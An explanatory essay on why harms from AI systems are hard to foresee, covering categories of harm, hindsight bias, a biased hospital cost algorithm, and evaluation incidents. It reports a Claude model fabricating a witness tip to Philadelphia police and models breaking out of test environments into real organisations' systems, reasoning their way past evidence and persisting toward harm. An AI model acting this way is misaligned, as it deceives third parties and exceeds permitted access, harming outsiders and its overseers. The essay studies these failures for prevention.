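# Why harms from AI systems are hard to foresee

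## Five ways an AI system can cause harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do jobs that used to need human judgement, such as recognising faces, ranking search results, writing text and forecasting demand. Most of them apply patterns learned from large amounts of data, so nobody has written out their behaviour rule by rule. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is its deployer. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT, but if an insurance company answers its customers with a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the insurer is the deployer.

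Developers usually test a system before they release it, and many publish the risks they expect, but harm still occurs. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public collection of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database then held more than 1,200 entries, including wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and fatal crashes of cars with driver assistance. Whether anyone could have foreseen a particular harm depends a good deal on how the system caused it, and there are at least five ways this can happen.

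The most familiar way an AI system causes harm is through error, when it does something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as giving a wrong answer or taking an unwanted action. For example, a dictation program might write "fifty milligrams" when the nurse said "fifteen."

An AI system can also cause harm while doing what its developer built it to do. For example, a video app might keep picking the clip that a fourteen-year-old wants to see next, so she stays up watching and sleeps only four hours on a school night.

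Misuse means a person uses the system to do harm, against the developer's stated purpose. For example, a scammer might use a speech generator to copy a young man's voice, then phone his grandmother and ask for bail money.

An interaction effect is a harm that arises between systems, or between a system and the people and infrastructure around it, even though each part may work acceptably alone. For example, suppose a clinic's booking program cancels any appointment that the patient doesn't confirm by email. If a patient's email program files automated messages in a folder she never opens, she could miss the request and lose her surgery date.

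Last, an aggregation effect is negligible or invisible in a single use and appears only across many uses. A navigation app that sends one driver through a village to save two minutes does no measurable damage. But if it gives the same advice to several thousand drivers a day, children in the village can no longer cross the road safely.

One event can involve several of these at once. They still need separate treatment, because the methods for finding them differ.

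### What a test for errors leaves out

To test a system for errors, a tester runs it on inputs for which she knows the right answer and counts the mismatches. This works well for the dictation program but misses the harm from the video app, which passes because every recommendation is a match, even though a better score may well mean that users sleep less. The speech generator also passes because it copies the voice very well, and the same output would delight a man who had lost his own voice to illness. The tester probably never runs the booking program together with anyone's email program. The navigation app passes because the village road really is two minutes faster for any single driver she tests.

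Harm from an AI system can appear far from the system itself. In 2016 the Chicago police rolled out ShotSpotter, which uses acoustic sensors to detect gunfire. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation of the six years that followed, which found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level. Officers checking on possible gunshots were unavailable for other calls. As a result, the police set out later for emergency calls from the public, arrived later, and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Finding these effects required comparing response times across the city before and after the rollout, because testing the sensors against recordings of real gunfire would not have revealed them.

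The remedies differ as much as the tests do. Hoffmann argues that security measures may reduce misuse but do nothing about a working system in the wrong setting, and that performance standards will not fix the limits of a human supervisor. Because an AI model lacks the context to tell which users are criminals, a misuse safeguard that stops it from writing fraudulent emails will probably also block some honest ones.

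### How published schemes divide the same ground

Researchers have sorted AI harms in many ways, and comparing a few of the schemes shows which routes they tend to leave out. Hoffmann, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, derived six "mechanisms" of harm from more than 200 incidents in the database and then checked them against a random sample of 200. The mechanisms fit the five routes roughly as follows.

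| Mechanism | What happens | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | Error |
| Integration harm | A working system has unintended side effects in its setting | Correct operation |
| AI misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Misuse |
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | Misuse |
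| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes the system behave harmfully | Misuse |
| Failures of human oversight | A human and a machine fail as a team | Interaction |
| No counterpart | Small effects add up over many uses | Aggregation |

Some harms do not fit neatly into these categories. Hoffmann counts biased output as a failure of the system, but a system that predicts its target accurately and treats one group worse because somebody chose the target badly has made no error in the sense used above, so that harm belongs under correct operation. Harm by design does not fit well under misuse, since the developer of an app for making fake nude pictures shares the user's purpose. This hardly matters for the question of foresight, because a developer who wants the harm has already foreseen it.

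Integration harm covers two different kinds of cases. In one of Hoffmann's examples, Starbucks deployed a scheduling program across its stores that allocated shifts according to predicted customer traffic. Staff schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied widely. The harm clearly came from correct operation, because the program did its task and that task didn't include meeting the workers' need for a predictable income. ShotSpotter is closer to interaction harm, because the damage came from how its alerts affected the rest of a police force's work.

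Failed oversight, by contrast, nearly always arises from an interaction between software and the people and rules around it. NarxCare is a program that gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some states law enforcement can see the data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who feared for their licences relied heavily on the scores, and patients in real pain had trouble getting medication. An arrangement like this can hurt people even if no single part is faulty. Often one part is faulty as well. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat an English test on behalf of immigrants to Britain, and over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious.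 A result became invalid only if two members of staff agreed, which they did in more than half of the flagged cases, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. The software erred, but the harm also depended on staff who continued with the process despite seeing nearly everyone flagged as a cheat.

Hoffmann deliberately leaves aggregation out of her six mechanisms. Her method requires a direct link between a system's behaviour and the harm, and she excludes harms that do not occur as discrete events, such as AI's energy consumption, overreliance on AI in education, and the effects of AI companions on human relationships. That is reasonable for a study of incidents. But Hoffmann suggests the mechanisms as a starting point for companies that must model risks under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a company could work through all six conscientiously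 without considering the total effect of its product.

A second scheme, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts risks that people have written about instead of events. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and classifies each by its cause, using three variables: whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each variable also has an "other" value for unclear cases. An earlier edition, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), cross-tabulated the three variables for 1,612 risks, and only two combinations made up at least a tenth of the total. They were intentional human action after deployment (18%), which is roughly misuse, and unintentional action by an AI system after deployment (15%), which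 is roughly error.

The other three routes are hard to place in that grid. The coders recorded one main cause for each risk, but an interaction effect often has no main cause. The scheme also has no variable for the number of uses, so it cannot capture aggregation. Correct operation is hard to code because the scheme defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The teenager's lost sleep counts as intentional only if the app's developer expected it to result from pursuing watch time, so a coder has to decide what the developer foresaw before she can fill in the column.

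*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) came closer to covering those missing routes. At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where people use it unethically. The paper added a third category, structure, meaning how a technology shapes the environment and incentives people act under, and how those incentives shape the technology in turn. Its example is the European railway network before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war.

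They also offer a useful test, which is that a risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same whatever any one person did. In an accident or a misuse, by contrast, a single engineer or criminal could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. Many interaction and aggregation effects are structural by this test. Harms from correct operation often are not, because a single developer could have given the system a different target, so the three routes that the older division missed are not all structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a category defined by the importance of structural causes would have vague boundaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps a similar three-way division, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises, in *International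 AI safety report 2026*, as malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk.

Sorting harms by route often gives little help in anticipating who or what will suffer. Someone who knows that a harm came from correct operation still does not know whose sleep or wages to watch. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about schemes built around a system's failures. The paper reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped harms by the kind of damage, for example whether a system demeans people, denies them resources or works worse for them.

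### Three things that "hard to foresee" can mean

People say that a harm was hard to foresee in three quite different situations, and they tend to slide between them.

Sometimes nobody could have connected the system to the harm with the knowledge and tools of the time. Hoffmann accepts that some incidents are of this kind, but clear examples are scarce, partly because the claim has to hold for everyone. The engineers who laid Europe's first railways are perhaps a fair example, but the staff officers who later wrote the mobilisation timetables are a much weaker one.

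In other cases someone could have found the problem, but nobody looked. Arkansas's home care programme for people with disabilities began using an algorithm to allocate hours of care based on a health questionnaire. Many people lost a large part of their hours although their health had not changed. Although they complained repeatedly, neither the state agency nor the company that supplied the software found anything wrong until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. They then found mistakes in how the algorithm handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. Hoffmann reports that these mistakes had produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

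Sometimes developers know about a risk and release the system anyway. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. They did not foresee that particular death, and people rarely foresee harm in such detail, but they knew they had disabled the car's emergency brake.

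Outsiders have difficulty telling these situations apart. Hoffmann describes a spectrum from the truly unforeseeable through negligence to "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm", and says that placing a case on it with certainty would require knowledge of the company's decisions that outsiders generally lack. She treats a borderline harm as unintentional unless she has evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible rule for classifying harms, but the label "unintentional" will cover some harms that people foresaw. Outsiders also can't count on companies to supply the missing evidence. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) observes that without laws or reporting standards, developers and deployers have little incentive to admit to problems that could cost them money or damage their reputation.

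### Why harms look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is an error in the opposite direction, and it affects anyone who studies past failures. Once an event has happened, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003).

His subjects, students in Israel, read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, including the small number of Gurkha fighters, their bravery, the difficult mountains and the early British defeats. The students then gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a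 final sentence stating which outcome had really happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

English-speaking students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% in the group that did not know the outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons over several events and groups of students. In every one, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also seemed to change how students judged the evidence. A Hebrew-speaking group rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered on a seven-point scale. The remark that British officers learned caution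 only after sharp reverses received an average rating of 4.3 from students who had read no outcome and 5.8 from those who had read that the British won.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. This instruction barely helped, and the average gain was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess how other students who did not know it had answered, and the gain was 8.7 points. The third result matters most for anyone judging a developer, because the judge also has to imagine the view of someone who did not yet know the outcome, which those students failed to do.

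The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), one of the failures, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. But the literature supporting the bias is very large. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own retrospective, reports that later studies have found the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real settings, and that other fields have implicated it in problems from medical diagnosis to safety engineering. The bias is probably real, but the 10.8 points should not be treated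 as a constant to subtract from a verdict.

Even an unbiased observer would be misled by a set of cases chosen because harm occurred. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make 1,000 releases and 50 of them do serious harm, and that an employee raised a concern beforehand in 90% of the harmful releases and 60% of the harmless ones. Anyone who studies only the 50 disasters will find an ignored warning in 45 of them and conclude that the companies should have known. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." But 570 harmless releases also had warnings. Of the 615 releases with a warning, 45 did harm, or about 7%, compared with 5% of all releases. A warning therefore indicated a somewhat higher risk, but far less than someone who studied only the disasters would think.

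The record is also selective because it includes a harm only if somebody noticed it and traced it to an AI system. The harms that were hardest to see are therefore likely to be missing, and the recorded harms will look easier to predict than AI harms in general.

None of this excuses a developer who had the evidence, but it does affect how one should examine a past case. Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, but helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. Three questions help with that reconstruction for any case.

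Dated test results, launch criteria and design documents record what the developer measured or assumed at the time, regardless of what happened later. The developer of the video app, for example, might have measured watch time and assumed that people who keep watching are glad they did.

The person in a position to see the harm is often someone other than the developer. In Arkansas, the people who lost their care hours saw the damage at once, though they could not see the code. In Chicago, only someone with the dispatch records for the whole city could have seen the harm, not an individual officer or caller.

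Hindsight is most misleading when we ask what would have revealed the harm earlier, because once the harm is known, anyone can design a test that catches it. A fair answer names a check that a particular person could have run at the time, with data they had or could have got, and that most of the harmless releases would have passed.

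## Error: a false witness report sent to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test of its model Claude Haiku 4.5 on the live internet. The test gave the model randomly chosen web pages and told it to make up an example task for each page and carry it out. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about open homicide cases. The page described a real killing and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness and sent it.

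Anthropic disclosed this and several other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the wording of the tip. The supposed witness recalls "seeing someone matching the description" around a certain street, a real one that the model had taken from the page. But the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The supposed witness also asks the police to get in touch, though the model left the fields for a name and contact details empty.

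Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, enter personal data or submit "anything destructive", but had not told it to avoid forms.

This counts as an error in the sense used here, since nobody at Anthropic wanted to send invented evidence to a murder inquiry. It is an odd error, though, because the model generated a task that suited the page, carried it out, and on a literal reading broke none of the rules. A tester who scored the run on whether the model completed a plausible task within its instructions might well have given it full marks.

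### What the police received

The tip went into the department's records and triggered a notification email, which landed in a spam folder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), police say no person reviewed the tip and it never went to the Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. The department learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted it, which police say happened on 7 October and Anthropic says happened on 8 October. Officers then searched the tip records and found it.

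The department called the delay "unacceptable". It added in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and investigators, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases in its report as minimal.

That seems right about the effect in this case. No detective spent an hour on the tip. Even if the email had reached an inbox, an officer would probably have dropped it, because it was vague and asked for a call without giving a number. But if the page had included a description of a suspect, the same sentence could have looked like a sighting of that person on a particular street.

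Anthropic can take little credit for the outcome because, as Novaknown points out, nothing on the company's side caught the tip. The police credited their own human review with limiting the damage, but a spam filter stopped the tip before it reached a human reviewer.

### Why the list of forbidden actions had a gap

Someone who writes a list of forbidden actions has to work from the bad outcomes she can think of. For a model free to act on websites, the obvious ones are buying something, getting into somebody's account, giving away private information and deleting data. Anthropic's list is sensible and covers all of these, but it has no rule about telling people false things. To include one, its author would have had to imagine a page where a stranger reads what the model typed and acts on it.

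Random selection makes it much harder to write a complete list of forbidden actions. The web contains murder tip lines, benefit claims, complaints about named doctors, reports of drug side effects and guestbooks for the dead. Whoever writes the list has to think of every such page in advance, because the test could land on any that they missed. The testers presumably picked pages at random to produce situations that nobody would have chosen, which are the ones a list is least likely to cover.

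The ban on submitting "anything destructive" looks like an attempt to cover whatever the other four bans left out. But the model has to decide in the middle of a task whether such a general word applies. Programmers usually call an operation destructive when it deletes or overwrites something, and a tip only adds a record. The tip might count under a broader definition, but then the model would need to consider what a detective might do with it days later.

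A longer list would not have solved the whole problem. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because, according to Anthropic, it expected one more confirmation page. The instructions covered this situation, but Claude misjudged which button was the last one.

### What a list of permitted actions would have changed

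The alternative is to list what the model may do and forbid everything else. Computer security engineers call this an allowlist, and they call a list of forbidden actions a denylist. If the test had allowed Claude only to read pages, follow links and use a site's own search box, Claude would have had no permission to send the tip, and nobody would have needed to anticipate murder inquiries.

Anthropic had already used an allowlist on a related problem before July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a security drive that began in April. Because of that drive, the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and a connection must be approved before it can work. The company concedes that the drive did not cover its evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. An allowlist is therefore a fair answer to what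 could have prevented the tip, since people at the same company were already using the idea.

A strict allowlist would have considerably reduced the test's coverage. Websites use forms for nearly everything beyond displaying text, including library catalogues, train timetables and mortgage calculators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 1,000 random pages 400 offer only reading, 350 have a search box or a calculator, and 250 have a form that sends a message to a person or an organisation. A rule that allows only reading leaves 400 pages usable. Allowing searches and calculators as well raises that to 750, though somebody then has to decide which forms count as searches. The remaining 250 include the murder tip line and most of the situations in which a model could mislead a stranger, and a tester would very much want to see how the model behaves there. With a strict allowlist, Anthropic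 would not have found out that Haiku 4.5 will make up a sighting.

A better arrangement might let the model press the button while separate software blocks the message and records it. The tester would still see what the model decided to do, and the police would receive nothing. This would have worked even though the confirmation page was missing, because it does not depend on the model recognising the last step. The main drawback is that the tester would not see how the real site responds, such as by returning an error or asking a second question. Offline copies of websites have the same drawback, and building them for random pages is a lot of work.

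Anthropic's own response was more drastic. According to Bot Mutiny, by the time Anthropic published its October report, it had turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour, and had moved some tests offline or stopped running them. It had also built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in testing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the engineers already knew about those cases when they built the tools.

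### Seventy-two days in the logs

Anthropic keeps transcripts of what models write and do in its tests, so it could have read the false tip on 19 July. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and shut the test down the same day. It told the police nine days later, which it says was as soon as its technical review was complete.

The department had the tip but no reason to suspect that a machine had written it. Only Anthropic could see where it came from, and nobody there was checking. The company had started reviewing old transcripts in July, and Novaknown reports that it began with its cybersecurity tests and left "lower-risk" ones, such as the random web pages, until last. That order is reasonable when time is limited. But it relies on the same guesses about danger as the original instructions, so a harm nobody had thought to forbid was also likely to be among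 the last anyone looked for.

The person running the test could have caught the false report by having a program list, once a day, every piece of text the model had sent to an outside website. Most entries would have been search terms and postcodes, so harmless tests would have passed and a made-up witness statement would have stood out. Someone reading the list could have noticed that the model was writing to strangers without having to predict what it would say.

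Earlier discovery of the July tip might also have prevented some later visa applications. Novaknown relays press reports that Anthropic's agents (models working through a task on their own) submitted 20 visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Someone who had read the tip within a week would have had reason to hold back other form submissions before August.

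### What the first search missed

A more serious incident prompted the review that eventually reached the tip. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

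The tests were break-in exercises in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine on the network. Anthropic uses them before a release to measure a model's capabilities, so it runs them without some of the safeguards in its public products. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were online. Each company had misunderstood the arrangement, and neither knew about the connection.

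Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic was initially able to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the review, although the earliest dated from April. Before the review, the company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts, which was likely to miss incidents this rare.

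The instructions had the same kind of gap as those for the random web pages. They set no limits on where a model could look for the secret, presumably because everyone involved thought the environment was sealed. Anthropic's guidance of 31 August closes this gap with something close to an allowlist. Every prompt for a cybersecurity test should now state the targets, the permitted actions and the boundaries of the network. It should also include an instruction not to use the internet, rather than a statement that there is no internet, because such a statement may turn out to be false.

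On 9 September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which involved an early version of another model and dated from January, three months before what the company had called the earliest. In the July review, reviewers had used an AI agent to search the many transcripts quickly for relevant ones, and the agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

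Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Even a search of that size can only find what its designers chose to look for. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip nineteen days after publishing the result. The two findings are compatible, since a false tip is much less serious than a break-in. But anyone who had taken the search of 481 million transcripts as an assurance that the models had done nothing else improper on the internet would have been wrong.

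### A dispute about the cause

By the end of July, Anthropic knew roughly what the models had done in the first three incidents. Its explanation of why they had done it changed over the next six weeks.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. The models had been told that nothing around them was real. They wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

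On 31 August the company still blamed operational security, but it also blamed two faults in the models themselves. In September it named these as biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

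Several experiments led to this change, most of them on a model called Claude Mythos 5. In one, researchers took each piece of output the model had received from the systems around it and showed it, without context, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of them. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but did not reliably do so while working on the task.

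In another experiment, the researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, edited the record to make the internet look more real, and reran the model many times from there. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful actions stayed at about 45%. That rate should have fallen sharply if the model had been acting on an honest mistake about its surroundings.

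A third result somewhat favours the July explanation. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the false statement in the instructions probably did matter. The model would have behaved better with definite information about where it was running, but a more careful model would have stopped on far weaker evidence.

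The researchers also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three steps since reading it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control a model with a well-written list of what is permitted or forbidden, because what the model does after reading the rules can weaken their effect.

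The newest model's decision to stop the attack may have been luck. When the researchers re-ran its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the alternative versions.

These figures are uncertain because AI graders classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand. An edited transcript may also produce behaviour that the original situation would not. Even so, the September account rests on much better evidence than the July one, which relied mostly on the models' own words. The revision was also unwelcome news for Anthropic, because a habit of reasoning is harder to fix than a connection left open by mistake, and the company could not find a single root cause for the habit in the models' training.

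Outsiders continued to disagree about the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September findings and still blamed the set-up, on the grounds that the environment had given the model false information and the model had believed it. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but also that Claude should behave well when such protections fail.

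Both explanations can be true, because the harm needed an open connection and a model that would use it. Under the first, the incidents are an interaction effect, in which two companies each relied on an assumption about the other's work. Under the second, they are errors by the models. Someone entering them in an incident database could reasonably have classified them as an interaction effect in early August and would have had good grounds to classify them as errors by mid-September, although what the models had done to the three organisations had not changed. The choice also affects whether a developer seals the environment or retrains the model, and either fix alone would leave the other problem in place.

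The explanation of the Philadelphia tip could change in the same way. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That hardly fits the tip, because nothing on the page blocked the model. Anthropic suggests that Claude was only producing example content in this case and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. This is again a claim about what a model was trying to do, and this time Anthropic added that its view may change with further analysis.

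## Correct operation: a hospital algorithm that predicted costs accurately

The harm in this case came from a commercial algorithm that did its intended job well, unlike in the case of the false tip in Philadelphia. Hospitals across the United States used it to choose patients for extra care, and it passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose.

The extra care came from programmes that give people with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse, more appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and assume that these are the patients with the greatest need. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The hospital studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) automatically put forward patients with scores in the top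 3%. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it sent the family doctor some background data and asked whether the patient should join. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

No data set measures need directly, so the maker had to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity to predict in its place. It chose each patient's total medical spending over the following year, which was a popular choice. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is appealing because it sums up a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning.

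### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, where selection became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

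The same comparison for spending showed almost no gap, so the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

Both results can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients struggle to get care because of transport, work and childcare, and that distrust and discrimination affect relations between Black patients and their doctors. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient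 specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect of people who get treatment late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two women are candidates for one place in a program that provides a nurse. Ruth has three chronic conditions. She lives near a clinic, sees her specialists regularly and will have $12,000 in medical bills next year. Denise has five conditions, but she loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor and skips most of her appointments, so her bills will come to $9,000. An algorithm that predicts both bills to the dollar ranks Ruth first, so she gets the nurse, even though a nurse could help Denise with her missed appointments.

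More accuracy would not have helped Denise. A less accurate algorithm that overestimated her bills by $4,000 would have given her the place. The algorithm can also deny her the place without using her race, which the real one left out of its inputs.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the size of the effect. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

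The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual health during the year, not from a repaired algorithm. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, a model that predicted total costs selected a top group that was 14.1% Black, and one that predicted chronic conditions selected a group that was 26.7% Black. That is nearly double, but well short of 46.5%, probably in part because a model has to predict patients' health in advance.

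### Why the accuracy test passed

Developers test a cost prediction by comparing it with the patient's later bills. The algorithm predicted $9,000 for Denise, and her bills came to $9,000, so the prediction counts as a success. But the algorithm learned from insurance claims, which record only the care people received. An appointment Denise skipped leaves no claim, so it is missing from both the training data and the test data. Even a careful developer who checked the accuracy separately for each race would have been reassured.

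Buyers had no better information. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, but it also judged them by how well they predicted costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they had the hospital's health records as well as the claims. They could link each score to diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They also knew what the algorithm took in and what it was trying to predict, which outsiders rarely learn about a commercial product.

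But the maker could have found the problem too. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the company, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 insured patients. The company found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It therefore had, or could get, the data it needed, and only had to check whether patients with equal scores were equally ill. An algorithm with a better target would have passed that check. The company also had a reason to check, since researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same need. Nothing in the paper suggests that the company knew about the bias.

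Doctors could notice when a patient was sicker than her score suggested, and they had the final say for most candidates. But their decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients who joined the programme, which was 19.2%. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made it 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the gap. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

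Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting costs a reasonable choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and the most expensive patients may offer the largest savings. But they also cite evidence that the programmes do not reduce overall spending. The programmes mainly prevent the crises that put people in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a hospital that cared only about money might have done better to predict avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays. When the researchers tried this, 21% of the top group was Black.

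### Changing the target

The researchers and the company then changed the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They were still working on a version for release when the paper appeared, and the researchers were not paid for this work.

An algorithm that predicts a better target than cost can look worse to buyers. In the hospital's data, the top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, while the top group chosen by the model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1%. A buyer who judged by cost would rate the second model about a quarter worse, even though the patients it chose accounted for more of the illness.

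In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on such tools under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. As issued, the rule barred hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through these tools. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so the duty would have covered it. But someone checking its inputs for race would have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in what the algorithm was built to predict.

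Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, propose a way to find such faults before anyone builds a system. They reviewed 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, but left out deliberate misuse. They argue that some ideas for AI systems are flawed before anyone writes code, and that later repairs can even make a bias worse. In their method, a team compares the performance a task requires with the performance a model can realistically reach. This would have exposed the hospital algorithm's fault only if the team had described the task as finding people who need care, because the model would have looked more than good enough at predicting costs. The hospital case also suggests that late repairs can work if they change the target.

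### Gunshot alerts and emergency calls

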